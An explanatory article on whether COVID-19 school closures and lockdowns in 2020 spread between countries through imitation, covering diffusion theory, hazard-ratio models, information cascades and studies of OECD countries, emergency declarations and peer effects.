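# Cross-national imitation in the spread of COVID-19 lockdowns in 2020

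## What governments did between January and April 2020

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease that doctors first identified in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. Governments had no vaccine to offer in the following months, so they turned to nonpharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are public measures against an epidemic other than drugs or vaccines, such as closing schools or banning gatherings. The most drastic NPI was the lockdown, a legally binding, general restriction on leaving home or on most work and social contact. A country that only closed its schools had adopted an NPI but had not locked down.

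In late January only China had imposed lockdown measures on a large scale. By the end of March most of the world's governments had adopted some of them, mostly within a two-week period. The epidemics they faced differed widely. Italy had counted hundreds of deaths when it locked down, while several governments closed every school in the country without a recorded case. Researchers have since argued about how much governments were responding to the virus and how much to one another.

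### From Wuhan to the closures of March

On 31 December 2019, China alerted the World Health Organization (WHO) to a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. On 23 January 2020, the authorities closed the city, halting public transport and stopping residents from leaving. China had 557 confirmed cases that day, according to the WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). The committee, a panel of experts that advises the WHO's head, was divided over whether the outbreak was an international emergency.

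A week later, on 30 January, the panel agreed that the outbreak was an international emergency. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, a formal alarm under the treaty that governs how states report and respond to outbreaks. The WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reported 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. It advised governments to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and promote social distancing "commensurate with the risk", and it recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. Many governments restricted international travel anyway, but few took other measures in response to the declaration. *Diffusion by Leadership* (Shen and Vega, 2025), a statistical study of how five measures spread, found little change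 in adoption after it.

Europe's first large outbreak surfaced in northern Italy in late February, when confirmed cases rose from three to 150 over a weekend, as The Week's *Coronavirus hits Italy as fears of global pandemic rise* reported. On 23 February the Italian government sealed off eleven towns with a total of about 50,000 inhabitants and closed their schools and all but essential businesses. Two weeks later it extended the quarantine to 16 million people across the north. On 9 March it signed a decree extending the restrictions to the whole country (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 9 marzo 2020*, 2020). By then Italy had 9,172 confirmed cases and 463 deaths, according to Al Jazeera's *Italy under coronavirus lockdown* (2020).

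Two days after the Italian decree, Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. He cited more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries and 4,291 deaths, and complained of "alarming levels of inaction" (WHO, 2020). The declaration had no legal force, unlike the emergency declared on 30 January. Tedros said that the new label did not change the WHO's assessment of the threat (PAHO, *WHO characterizes COVID-19 as a pandemic*, 2020).

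School closures give the clearest record of what happened next, because UNESCO, the UN's education agency, was already counting them. UNESCO's *291 million students out of school due to COVID-19* (2020), published on 7 March, listed 14 countries with nationwide closures and 13 with local ones. By 10 March, UNESCO's *COVID-19 Educational Disruption and Response* (2020) listed 16 of each. A week later, 102 countries had closed every school and another 11 had closed some, according to UNESCO's *Half of world's student population not attending school*. American School & University's *School closings prompted by coronavirus have affected more than 1.5 billion students* (2020) reported UNESCO's count for 25 March, which was 165 countries and 87.1% of the world's students.

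National lockdowns came soon after the school closures, in Spain on 14 March, France on 17 March and the United Kingdom on 23 March. Governments relaxed these measures very little in April. The UNICEF report *COVID-19 and School Closures* (2021) shows that schools were fully closed in about 150 countries through the early weeks of the pandemic and that this number began to fall only in May.

### How closely the moves bunched

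The bunching is most surprising among rich countries, which had the means to decide for themselves. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost 80% of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March. The four come from five measures plotted in the study: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement inside the country and running public information campaigns. (A footnote lists closing public transport instead of information campaigns, but only nine OECD countries closed transport nationwide, so the graph is more reliable.) Agreement on information campaigns means less than agreement on the other measures, because a campaign costs a government almost nothing.

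Shen and Vega counted 157 countries that closed their schools within 56 days of the first country to do so, 140 of them within a month. Workplace closures, the slowest to spread of the five measures they tracked, reached 104 countries in 80 days. Policies rarely spread this fast. Shen and Vega mention a hospital financing reform that took 18 years to spread across the OECD.

Forty-one countries adopted at least one of the five measures before recording their first case, on average more than two weeks before. Thirteen of them closed their schools before their first case.

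Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and Oulhote (2021), in *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19*, compare the dates of the first reported case and the national closure of schools in each country. First cases came on average 62 days after 31 December, on 2 March, with a standard deviation of 18 days. School closures came on average 77 days after 31 December, on 17 March, with a standard deviation of only 7 days. The standard deviation measures how widely dates scatter around their average. If the dates followed a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of countries would have reported their first case between 13 February and 20 March, a span of more than a month, and about two thirds would have closed their schools between 10 and 24 March, a span of two weeks.

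### What the records capture and what they miss

Most of this research uses the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which Hale, Angrist and colleagues describe in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*. About 400 volunteers used press releases, official briefings and news reports to code what each government had in force each day, and second coders reviewed their entries. The volunteers coded most measures on a short scale, such as 0 (no measure) to 3 for school closing. They also marked whether the measure was "general", covering the whole country, or "targeted" at part of it.

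The tracker's best-known product is the stringency index, a daily score from 0 to 100 of how strict a government's measures are. It is the simple average of nine components, eight for closures and restrictions and one for public information campaigns. Each component is the coded level divided by the highest possible level, times 100, with half a level subtracted first if the measure covers only part of the country. A stay-at-home order at level 2 out of 3 scores about 67 if it is national (100 × 2/3) and 50 if it covers only a handful of towns (100 × 1.5/3). Where a mild national rule and a strict local one coexist, the coders enter the strict one, so sealing off a few towns can raise a whole country's score. The index also does not measure enforcement. Britain and France received the same code for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although only the French had to fill in a form before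 leaving the house.

Studies of how measures spread usually count only nationwide measures, which avoids the problem of the sealed towns but distorts the record in another way. Sebhatu and colleagues date an adoption to the day a measure covers the entire country, and Shen and Vega exclude anything a state, province or city decided. This omits Italy's eleven towns, so Italy appears to have first restricted movement in March. France closed schools in some areas on 7 March and everywhere on 16 March, and only the later date counts. Australia, Russia, the Seychelles and the United States never closed schools by national decision. Nearly every American state closed its schools separately, but a nationwide count treats the United States as never having closed them.

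Omitting local closures matters for the question of imitation because a closure confined to the outbreak area is what a government would order in response to its own epidemic. Without these closures, the response looks more uniform than it was. UNESCO's figures suggest that nationwide coding hides much of the early, local phase but little of the surge that followed. On 10 March, 16 of the 32 countries with any closed schools had closed them only locally, compared with 11 of 113 a week later. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues also reran their analysis with countries that had no national decision dated by when their last state or province closed its schools, and the results held.

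Counts of school closures in the same week also differ. Shen and Vega counted 31 countries that closed schools within five days of the pandemic declaration on 11 March, whereas UNESCO's total rose by 86 between 10 and 17 March. Part of the gap is probably due to the five-day window ending on a Sunday, which excludes closures that took effect on Monday 16 March, as France's did.

### Policy diffusion and the hazard ratio

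Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. The term applies whatever the reason; the second government may have seen good results abroad, feared looking slow, or simply copied the first. Similar responses don't count as diffusion if each government was reacting separately to the same event.

To look for diffusion, researchers mostly use event-history analysis, also known as survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live. Here the event is the adoption of a measure, and researchers estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a government that has not yet adopted the measure will do so on a given day. Countries that never adopt it stay in the data, recorded as not having adopted it by the end of the study.

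Researchers must also decide when to start counting the days until a government acts. Sebhatu and colleagues start at each country's first reported case. Shen and Vega start when the country's region reaches ten cases, which lets them include governments that acted before their own countries had any cases.

The results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a variable multiplies the chance that a government which has not yet acted will do so on a given day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 4% chance of closing its schools on any one day if no neighbour has closed its own, and that the hazard ratio for each neighbour that has is 1.5. The daily chance is then 6% with one such neighbour and 9% with two. If the number of such neighbours stays the same for a week, the chance that the government closes its schools by the seventh day is 25% with none and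 48% with two. A ratio of 1 would mean that neighbours make no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they slow a government down.

The most common version, the Cox model, gives the hazard on day *t* as h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx), where h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all countries that can vary in any way over time, x is the variable of interest, and exp(β) is its hazard ratio. With several variables in the model, each ratio describes the effect of one while the others stay fixed. This allowed Sebhatu and colleagues to report that neighbours' moves predicted adoption even after accounting for a country's own deaths, and Shen and Vega to separate the pandemic declaration from the number of earlier adopters. However, a hazard ratio describes timing and doesn't directly show what ministers were thinking.

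### The timing that local conditions would have produced

The dates on which countries closed schools had a standard deviation of 7 days, compared with 18 days for the dates of their first cases. If each government had looked only at its own cases and hospitals, and had followed the simplest rule of that kind by closing schools a fixed number of days after its first case, the two standard deviations would have been the same. If the wait had varied between countries for reasons unrelated to when the virus arrived, closure dates would have been even more spread out. The narrower spread is possible only if governments tended to wait less the later the virus arrived. Countries with cases in January waited weeks, while those with a first case in mid-March closed schools within days or had already closed them.

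Differences in hospital capacity would not have closed the gap. If severe cases double every three days, a country with four times as many intensive-care beds per head as another fills them only six days later. Because even large differences in capacity delay the shortage only briefly, the timing would have depended mainly on when the outbreak took off. Actual decisions did vary somewhat with capacity. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues found that a country one standard deviation better prepared for epidemics had a hazard ratio of 0.64 for closing schools, meaning it was roughly a third less likely to close them on a given day. Sebhatu and colleagues found that countries with more hospital beds moved more slowly. Shen and Vega, using another measure of health capacity, found no effect on any of the five policies they studied.

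The date of a country's first recorded case is an imperfect measure of when its outbreak began, since a country that tests little finds its first case late. A comparison with deaths is therefore useful. Hale and colleagues tracked 183 countries on an index that combines closures with testing and contact tracing. Nearly all of them reached a score of 50 out of 100 within about the same fortnight in mid-March, but the dates of their tenth deaths were much more scattered. In most countries the sudden tightening came before the tenth death, and in many before the tenth recorded case. If governments had responded only to their own outbreaks, the dates of tightening would have matched the dates of the tenth death far more closely, and more countries would have done what Italy did at first, closing the towns with the outbreak and widening the zone as the virus spread.

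Timing a lockdown by local deaths was not necessarily wiser, because the infection takes weeks to kill and a government that waited for its own tenth death was responding to infections that were weeks old. Governments that departed from local timing were not necessarily copying others, either. They could see from the deaths in Lombardy what the virus could do to a modern hospital system, and a minister could act on that information regardless of what the Italian government had decided.

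## What counts as imitation between governments

Dates alone cannot show whether a government was imitating Italy, because a minister alarmed by the deaths in Lombardy may sign the same decree in the same week as a minister copying Italy's lockdown.

*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012), a survey of research on how policies spread, traces the problem to 1889, when the British statistician Francis Galton objected to a paper comparing the marriage laws of different peoples. He said that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". The same problem arises with lockdowns. If twenty governments impose one, two may have weighed the matter for themselves and the other eighteen copied them, so counting each lockdown as an independent judgement could overstate the support for the policy.

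### Reacting to the same alarm

A common shock is an event that prompts many governments to act at once without any of them influencing another. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare the resulting uniformity to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain.

In their introduction to a set of studies on how markets and democracy spread, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) treat separate decisions as the default explanation for governments adopting similar policies. To claim diffusion, a researcher has to show that domestic conditions and shared events alone cannot predict when governments act. In March 2020 the shared events included the deaths in Lombardy and the WHO's pandemic declaration. If these events and domestic conditions fully explain the timing of lockdowns, governments would have locked down soon after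 the bad news, with the most exposed or most cautious going first, and a neighbour's decision would have made no further difference.

Governments can also act alike because they have similar plans. Saam, Friedrich and Engelhardt (2022) point out in *The value conflict between freedom and security* that national pandemic plans already provided for school closures. Two ministries following similar plans will close schools at a similar stage of an epidemic without consulting each other, so the closures are weak evidence of diffusion. The plans did not include border closures, so they cannot explain why governments closed their borders.

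*On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) limits the term "diffusion" to processes of "uncoordinated interdependence", which also excludes agreements. Governments that negotiate a joint closing date are cooperating rather than following one another.

### Learning from results and copying without them

A government learns when it changes its estimate of a policy's value because of the policy's results elsewhere or what other governments evidently know. Gilardi illustrates this with smoking bans. Some officials start out confident that a ban will cut smoking, while others expect people to smoke as much as before. They then compare cigarette consumption in countries with and without bans. Officials change their opinions more when the foreign figures are more consistent and their initial opinions are weaker. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating.

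Learning helps successful policies spread and holds back failures, but it requires waiting for results. Shen and Vega argue that governments had no time to wait in early 2020. This is largely true of Italy's national lockdown, because a lockdown takes some weeks to lower deaths and France followed Italy after eight days. But by then Wuhan had been locked down for more than seven weeks, and a WHO mission had praised China's lockdowns in a report of 28 February. A government could have learned from China's results while appearing to follow Italy.

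Imitation, also called emulation or mimicry, means copying a policy because others have adopted it, without evidence of its results. Gilardi recounts an extreme case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens. The Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and put Venezuela on its own blacklist, because Mexico's list had included it.

Most copying is less careless. According to Maggetti and Gilardi, advocates of a radical policy have to make the case for it, but as the policy spreads and becomes widely accepted, the burden of proof shifts to its opponents, who have to explain why their country should be different. Governments tend to copy those they regard as peers, often countries with which they share a language, a religion or a history.

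Shen and Vega reserve the word "imitation" for quick copying, in which governments adopt a policy without waiting for results. They cite the rushed privatisation of pensions in Latin America. They use "normative emulation" for the slow process in which campaigners must first persuade the world that a policy is proper. Their example is votes for women, whose supporters needed more than 80 years to reach a tipping point. Only quick copying could have spread lockdowns in March 2020.

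Learning is hard to distinguish from emulation when officials take shortcuts. Simmons and colleagues note that officials may attend to striking successes in familiar countries instead of surveying all the evidence. They describe research on public-sector job cuts in rich countries, where governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that a bigger public sector helped it. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons conclude that learning as economics textbooks describe it requires more information than governments can gather and interpret. A practical test is whether a government would have held back if the policy had visibly failed abroad, which indicates learning, or gone ahead as long as enough others did, which indicates emulation.

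### Rivals, patrons and authorities

Under competition, a government matches another's policy to attract or keep trade and investment. Tax cuts are the standard example. Governments respond to their economic rivals, wherever those rivals are. Gilardi explains that a country selling coffee to Europe is more likely to sign an investment treaty once other countries that sell coffee to Europe have signed, but not once countries that sell steel to North America have. A policy can spread even if it doesn't work as intended, as long as investors believe in it. Flat taxes took 21 years to spread this way among post-communist countries.

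Economic competition would at first discourage lockdowns, because a country that closes its factories while its rivals' stay open loses orders to them. Once the rivals have closed theirs, the country would lose fewer orders by locking down. Lockdowns could therefore spread through competition without any government imitating another.

Coercion occurs when a powerful state or lender uses threats or rewards to make a weaker government adopt a policy. For example, the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans, and the European Union sets requirements for countries that want to join. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude coercion from diffusion because diffusion implies that no central actor coordinates the spread. The WHO had neither the money nor the legal power to coerce governments in 2020, although Saam and colleagues suggest that other organisations' offers of financial support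 may have pressed some poorer countries to follow the WHO's advice.

Shen and Vega add a mechanism they call leadership, in which a government is free to refuse a policy but adopts it because an authority whose expertise it respects is deliberately promoting it. Two governments that both take the WHO's advice are not imitating each other, even if they act on the same day.

For lockdowns in the spring of 2020, these explanations lead to different expectations:

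| Explanation | Speed | Whose choice matters | Whether the policy's results elsewhere matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock | Days after alarming news | No other government's | No |
| Learning | Weeks, if governments wait for deaths to fall | Governments with visible results or better information | Yes |
| Emulation | Days after peers act | Peers and neighbours | No |
| Competition | Slow until rivals close, then faster | Economic rivals | Only through trade and investment |
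| Coercion | Depends on the pressure | A powerful state or lender | Not to the government under pressure |
| Following an authority | Days after a recommendation | A trusted expert body | Only to the authority |

Speed alone cannot show why lockdowns spread, since a common shock, emulation and a trusted authority could each produce a wave of closures within days. Evidence about who followed whom helps more, but researchers have often interpreted it loosely. A link between neighbours' decisions can show that governments influence one another, but it does not show why they do. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 studies of diffusion and found that researchers had used geographic proximity to measure learning ten times, emulation eleven times and competition three times. Of the 47 times researchers used an indicator to measure learning, only 18 involved the policy's success.

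### How an information cascade works

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that rational people can end up copying one another and ignoring what they know themselves. A sequence of such decisions is an information cascade. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year.

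Their model can be applied to lockdowns. Suppose a lockdown is either right for every government or wrong for every government, and both are equally likely at the outset. Governments decide one after another. Each has private evidence, such as reports from its own hospitals, that points to the right answer with probability 0.7. Each can see what earlier governments did, but not the evidence they had. A government whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

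The first government follows its own evidence, so the second can infer that evidence from the first's decision. If the second government's own evidence agrees, it makes the same decision. If the evidence disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and the second government tosses a coin.

Now suppose that the first two governments have locked down and the third has evidence against doing so. The third knows that the first had favourable evidence. The second either had favourable evidence too, or had unfavourable evidence and tossed a coin. The probability of two lockdowns is therefore:

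- if a lockdown is right, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595
- if a lockdown is wrong, 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

The third government's own unfavourable evidence has a probability of 0.3 if a lockdown is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Taking everything together, the probability that a lockdown is right is

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57.

A lockdown is still the better bet, so the third government imposes one even though its own evidence points against it. It would have locked down whatever its evidence showed, so the fourth government learns nothing from the third's decision and faces the same calculation, as does every government after it.

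If the first two governments instead stay open, every later government does too. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. Each pair has a 0.21 probability of splitting this way, so the chance that no cascade has begun after six governments is 0.21³, or less than 1%.

Suppose a lockdown is right. The first two governments both lock down with probability 0.595 and both refuse with probability 0.195. If they split, the process restarts, so the share of cascades that settle on the wrong policy is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 0.247. The share is the same if a lockdown is wrong.

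A government that relied only on its own evidence would choose wrongly 30% of the time. Copying slightly improves its chances, but it also makes governments err together. If a hundred governments decided alone, about thirty would choose wrongly. In a cascade, nearly all of them would choose rightly three times out of four and wrongly the other time. If the first eleven governments had instead published their evidence and every government had chosen what most of it supported, the choice would have been right 92% of the time.

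Even after a hundred lockdowns in a row, the chance that a lockdown was right would be only 75%, barely more than the 70% that one government's private evidence provides. The third government to lock down is learning, because it reasons soundly from what the first two evidently knew. A later government that is swayed by the number of lockdowns is emulating, because the lockdowns after the first two add no evidence.

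The outcome can be worse when the first government to act is slightly better informed than the rest. If its evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second government always does better to follow the first than to toss a coin, and so does every later government. All their choices then depend on the first government's evidence, so they end up with the wrong policy 29% of the time.

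Real governments had more information than the governments in this example. They could see published cases and deaths as well as each other's decisions, and they knew that a lockdown might suit Italy but not a country with few infections. They could also choose among many degrees of restriction, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. But a cascade can still form when people don't decide in strict sequence, and when they see only the latest few decisions or only the balance of adoptions and refusals.

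Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them. A single public finding, even one slightly weaker than one government's private evidence, can make governments consult their own evidence again. By contrast, conformity that depends on punishing outsiders grows stronger as more people conform. If an information cascade alone had kept lockdowns in place, good evidence against them should have changed governments' minds quickly.

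### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose a government closes its schools, and a neighbouring government infers that infections in that country are worse than the published figures. If the neighbour then closes its own schools because it now expects a larger outbreak at home, it is learning from what the first government appears to know, not imitating it. The inference is reasonable if the first government really had unpublished evidence. If the first government was itself following another, its decision was not evidence of a worse outbreak, and the neighbour was mistaken to treat it as such. Sharing case data promptly would prevent this mistake, but it would not deter a government that only wanted to match other governments' policies.

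Open borders can also make separate decisions look like imitation. When commuters and tourists carry the virus from one country to another, both countries may have outbreaks within days of each other and close their schools. This is neither imitation nor diffusion, because each government is responding to infections at home. A researcher whose data miss many of those infections could easily conclude that one government's policy influenced the other's.

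One country's policy may drive people across the border, for example if it closes bars and drinkers go to the neighbouring country instead. If the neighbour then closes its bars too, that is diffusion, because the first government's choice made the closure more likely. It is not imitation, because the neighbour is dealing with harm that the other policy caused. The two governments could prevent that harm by agreeing on a date in advance, but this would do nothing about infections already spreading on both sides.

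A government may also see from a neighbour's lockdown that people in a free society will obey one. Maggetti and Gilardi count this as learning, because governments can learn whether a policy is workable and politically popular as well as whether it achieves its goal. They cite research finding that policymakers were, under some circumstances, more likely to copy a policy that had helped the politicians behind it win re-election. This kind of learning can be fast, because empty streets are visible the day after a lockdown begins, while deaths take weeks to respond. That weakens Shen and Vega's argument that governments had no time to learn.

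Empty streets in another country, however, show only that a lockdown is possible, not that it saves enough lives to justify the harm it causes. A government that already thought a lockdown worthwhile and doubted only whether people would obey had good reason to act on the news, but other governments still lacked the evidence they needed most.

The hardest case is when voters ask why their government is slower than others. In an article for general readers about their study of OECD countries, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues say governments follow one another because others may know something they don't, and because none wants to be a laggard. They quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who wrote in 2020 that measures in one country put pressure on others through "fear of being accused of negligence".

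Whether a government that yields to voters is imitating other governments depends on why the voters wanted action. If pictures from Lombardy's hospitals frightened them, the government was responding to a common shock. If they saw a policy succeed abroad and demanded it at home, *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science* (Fundytus, Santamaria-Plaza and McLaren 2023) calls the process social contagion, in which citizens learn and the government responds. If voters complained only that other countries had acted, and ministers acted to end the complaints, the government was emulating those countries.

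Such ministers may be rational. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model in which managers copy one another to protect their reputation for ability, and voters may likewise forgive a minister more readily for a mistake that every other government made than for one made alone. But the decision to copy then carries no information about whether the policy works. The pressure to conform also grows with each government that adopts the policy, so ministers may keep it after the evidence no longer supports it, whereas a government in an information cascade would have reconsidered.

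## Evidence that neighbours' moves predicted closures and lockdowns

If governments followed one another in March 2020, for whatever reason, a government would have become more likely to close its schools or lock down once similar governments had done so, even if its own outbreak had not changed. Several groups of researchers have tested this, the first while the spring lockdowns were still in force. Most found the expected pattern, but they disagree about which governments others followed. In Africa, the decisions of bordering countries made no detectable difference.

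### Thirty-six rich countries

Sebhatu and colleagues tracked 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They chose this group partly because its members have similar economies, health services and political systems, which should make any influence other than the epidemic harder to detect. They recorded when each country adopted any of five nationwide measures: four restrictions and an information campaign. The analysis covers 138 of the 180 possible adoptions. The campaign counts as much as a ban on movement in this total, but the four measures that most of these countries adopted within two weeks were the restrictions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Follow my leader*.

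The key variable is adoption density, the number of countries in the same region that have already adopted the measure. The researchers preferred it to a worldwide count, which would rise even if every government were only reacting to the same pandemic. They expected nearby countries to have more influence because officials can observe them more easily, find their experience more relevant and suffer more when compared with them.

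The regions are only a rough measure of which countries are neighbours. They follow a United Nations scheme that puts Italy in southern Europe and France, Austria and Switzerland in western Europe. Italy therefore counts as a neighbour of Greece but not of those three countries, which border it.

Sebhatu and colleagues used a Cox model to compare countries that were the same number of days past their first reported case and test whether those with more neighbours that had adopted the measures acted sooner. They controlled for each country's cumulative deaths per 100,000 people, hospital beds, population density, income per head, tax revenue, income inequality, level of democracy, share of people aged 65 or older, and share of people living in cities.

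Each earlier adopter in the region multiplied a country's daily chance of adopting the same measure by 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Three more adopters would therefore multiply that chance by about 2.3, raising a 5% daily chance of closing schools to 11.5%. If nothing else changed for a week, the chance of closing them by the seventh day would rise from 30% to 57%. The size of the effect is uncertain. Across the confidence interval, three more adopters would multiply the daily chance by between 1.4 and 3.7.

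A country's own deaths poorly predicted when it acted. The estimated hazard ratio for one more death per 100,000 people was 0.097, where a value below 1 means slower action. The standard error implies an interval of roughly 0.007 to 1.4, which is compatible with a long delay, no effect or modestly faster action. One death per 100,000 was more than Italy had recorded when it locked down. Most other OECD countries acted with far fewer, so their death counts differed too little to explain who went first. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that governments were acting preventively. Their main results did not change when they used confirmed cases instead of deaths.

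Population density was the strongest predictor in the model, though the estimate was imprecise. A country with twice the density of another had about 1.6 times the daily chance of acting. For each additional hospital bed per 1,000 people, the chance was about 30% lower. Income per head, age structure and the share of people living in cities made no clear difference.

The neighbour effect held up in several checks. It appeared when the researchers analysed each restriction separately, and it was smaller but still present when they looked only at recommendations. A count of adopters across the whole OECD gave similar but weaker results, as one would expect if governments mainly watch those nearby. The main results also held when the researchers added an indicator for the WHO's pandemic declaration, but it overlapped so much with the neighbour counts that they left it out of the main model.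 That overlap calls for caution, because a regional count also rises when one alarming event prompts governments across a region to act at the same time.

### Democracies moved later but followed more closely

Sebhatu and colleagues measured democracy with an index from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of country experts to rate elections, freedom of expression and other institutions. The index runs from 0 for a pure dictatorship to 100 for a full electoral democracy. The OECD countries averaged 83, with a standard deviation of 9.

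Each additional point of democracy multiplied a country's daily chance of acting by 0.939, so a country ten points more democratic than another was about half as likely to act on a given day (0.939¹⁰ ≈ 0.53). The evidence is fairly thin, since the interval for a single point runs from 0.88 to just under 1. The delay was mainly in closing schools and workplaces.

The researchers had expected democracies to be slower, because parliaments, courts and public debate take time. They had not expected democracies to respond more strongly to their neighbours. To estimate this, they let the neighbour effect vary with the democracy score, D. The hazard ratio for one more adopting neighbour then becomes 0.471 × 1.013ᴰ:

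- at a score of 60, 0.471 × 2.17 ≈ 1.02, so a neighbour's decision makes almost no difference
- at the OECD average of 83, 0.471 × 2.92 ≈ 1.4, so each neighbour's decision raises the daily chance by about 40%

Few OECD countries score near 60, so the first figure depends on a handful of cases. Turkey and Hungary are the obvious outliers, but the results grew stronger when the researchers limited the influence of extreme scores.

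The same model shows how democracies could be both slower to act and more responsive to other countries in their region. When no country in the region has acted, a country ten points more democratic than another has only about 28% of the other's daily chance of acting. Each adopter in the region narrows the gap, and once five have acted, the figure is 54%.

This pattern could arise because democratic leaders have more to fear from voters and journalists who compare their government with others. Timing could also explain it. If the less democratic governments had mostly acted before the rush of mid-March, the strong democracies would have acted during it, when neighbour counts were high everywhere. Their decisions would then coincide with their neighbours' even if those governments ignored what their neighbours did.

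### Emergency declarations in 180 countries

Declaring a state of emergency gives a government legal powers it normally lacks and may allow it to suspend some rights. These declarations are a useful test of whether governments influence one another, because an epidemic does not strictly require them. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* that international human rights law allowed even lockdowns without a state of emergency.

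One study examined 180 states between 1 January and 12 June 2020 and found that 101 declared an emergency over COVID-19, nearly all of them between early March and early April. Such a wave had no precedent. *This time is different*, another study of these declarations, reports that at least 137 countries declared any emergency in the 30 years from 1985 to 2014.

For each day, Lundgren and colleagues counted the emergency declarations in each of seven world regions. They then estimated how a country's chance of being under an emergency varied with its region's count, controlling for a general trend over time, lasting differences between countries, the country's deaths and the strictness of its other measures. Countries with more declarations in their region were significantly more likely to declare an emergency. The number of COVID-19 deaths in a country made no significant difference, and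 50 countries declared an emergency before their first death from the disease.

Governments in different regions declared emergencies at about the same time but at very different stages of their regions' epidemics. East Asia's epidemic was already levelling off, while those in Latin America, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa were at a much earlier stage.

Countries that did not declare emergencies were also clustered by region. Lundgren said in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that Latin America, southern Europe and parts of Africa had an especially large share of the emergencies. South Asia had almost none. Countries in one region often have similar constitutions, which might have led them to similar choices without influencing each other. But the regional effect remained when the researchers accounted for emergency powers in the constitution, and when they grouped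 countries by continent instead.

Some governments resisted the regional trend. By the model's estimate, Trinidad and Tobago was very likely to declare an emergency, because many states in its region had done so and it was poorly prepared for a pandemic. Its prime minister said an emergency was unnecessary and would only give the police more power and reduce citizens' rights. Lundgren and colleagues attribute the decision not to declare one to the country's democratic institutions, which are stronger than those of most of its neighbours.

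Their most robust result was for democracy, but the relationship was not linear. Weak democracies were the most likely to declare emergencies. Autocrats already had most of the powers an emergency would bring, and leaders of established democracies risked more by claiming them. This is consistent with the OECD finding because almost all OECD countries are in the upper part of the democratic range, where both studies found that more democratic governments were more reluctant to take drastic steps.

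### Neighbours, political peers and shared languages

Ministers do not necessarily watch the countries in their own region, so Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020), in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, compared several kinds of peer. They analysed daily changes in social distancing policies during 2020 with fixed-effects models. These models rely on changes within each country, so permanent traits such as its size or location cannot produce the result. They found that governments imitated their geographic neighbours, their political peers (countries with similar levels of democracy) and countries that shared their language.

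Sebhatu and colleagues had left cultural ties out of their analysis because they saw no clear reason why these would affect such policies. The language result suggests that they did matter, perhaps because officials who share a language can learn from each other's decrees and scientific advice. These officials may also see their countries as part of one group and want to act like the rest of it, which would be emulation.

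Governments also seem to have changed which countries they imitated as the pandemic went on. *Global diffusion of COVID-19 policies* (An, Porcher and Tang, 2023) tracked nine NPIs in nearly 100 countries from 1 January 2020 to 1 June 2021. At first, governments followed nearby countries and those with similar institutions. These influences faded, while that of culturally similar countries grew. An and colleagues regard the change as a sign of learning, helped by a good fit between a policy and a country's culture. This is plausible for late 2020 and 2021, when governments had results to compare. For the rush of March 2020, the study supports the simpler finding that governments followed neighbours and countries with similar institutions.

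ECAEF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, which covers a later period in the OECD, found that policies spread from the nearest countries rather than from those that had best contained the virus. This gives less support to the idea that governments learned from each other's results.

In *The Sincerest Form of Flattery*, Givens and Mistur (2020) compared the overall strictness of governments' measures in pairs of countries, a design suited to finding out where a policy came from. They found that nationalist governments imitated one another, even after allowing for domestic conditions and for ties of language, trade, geography and politics.

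Their result matters because copying need not lead to stricter rules. Many of the nationalist leaders they describe played down the virus at first, and Britain kept its bars and nightclubs open while its northern European neighbours closed theirs. A government might have held back because similar governments were doing so. Counting closures alone would miss this, since a government that copies another's inaction adopts no measure to count.

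Givens and Mistur also describe contacts between these leaders. Donald Trump at first exempted Britain from his ban on travel from Europe and praised its response, and he and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro discussed joint research on an unproven malaria drug. These contacts do not show that any leader adopted or delayed a closure as a result, so the case for copying depends on the statistics.

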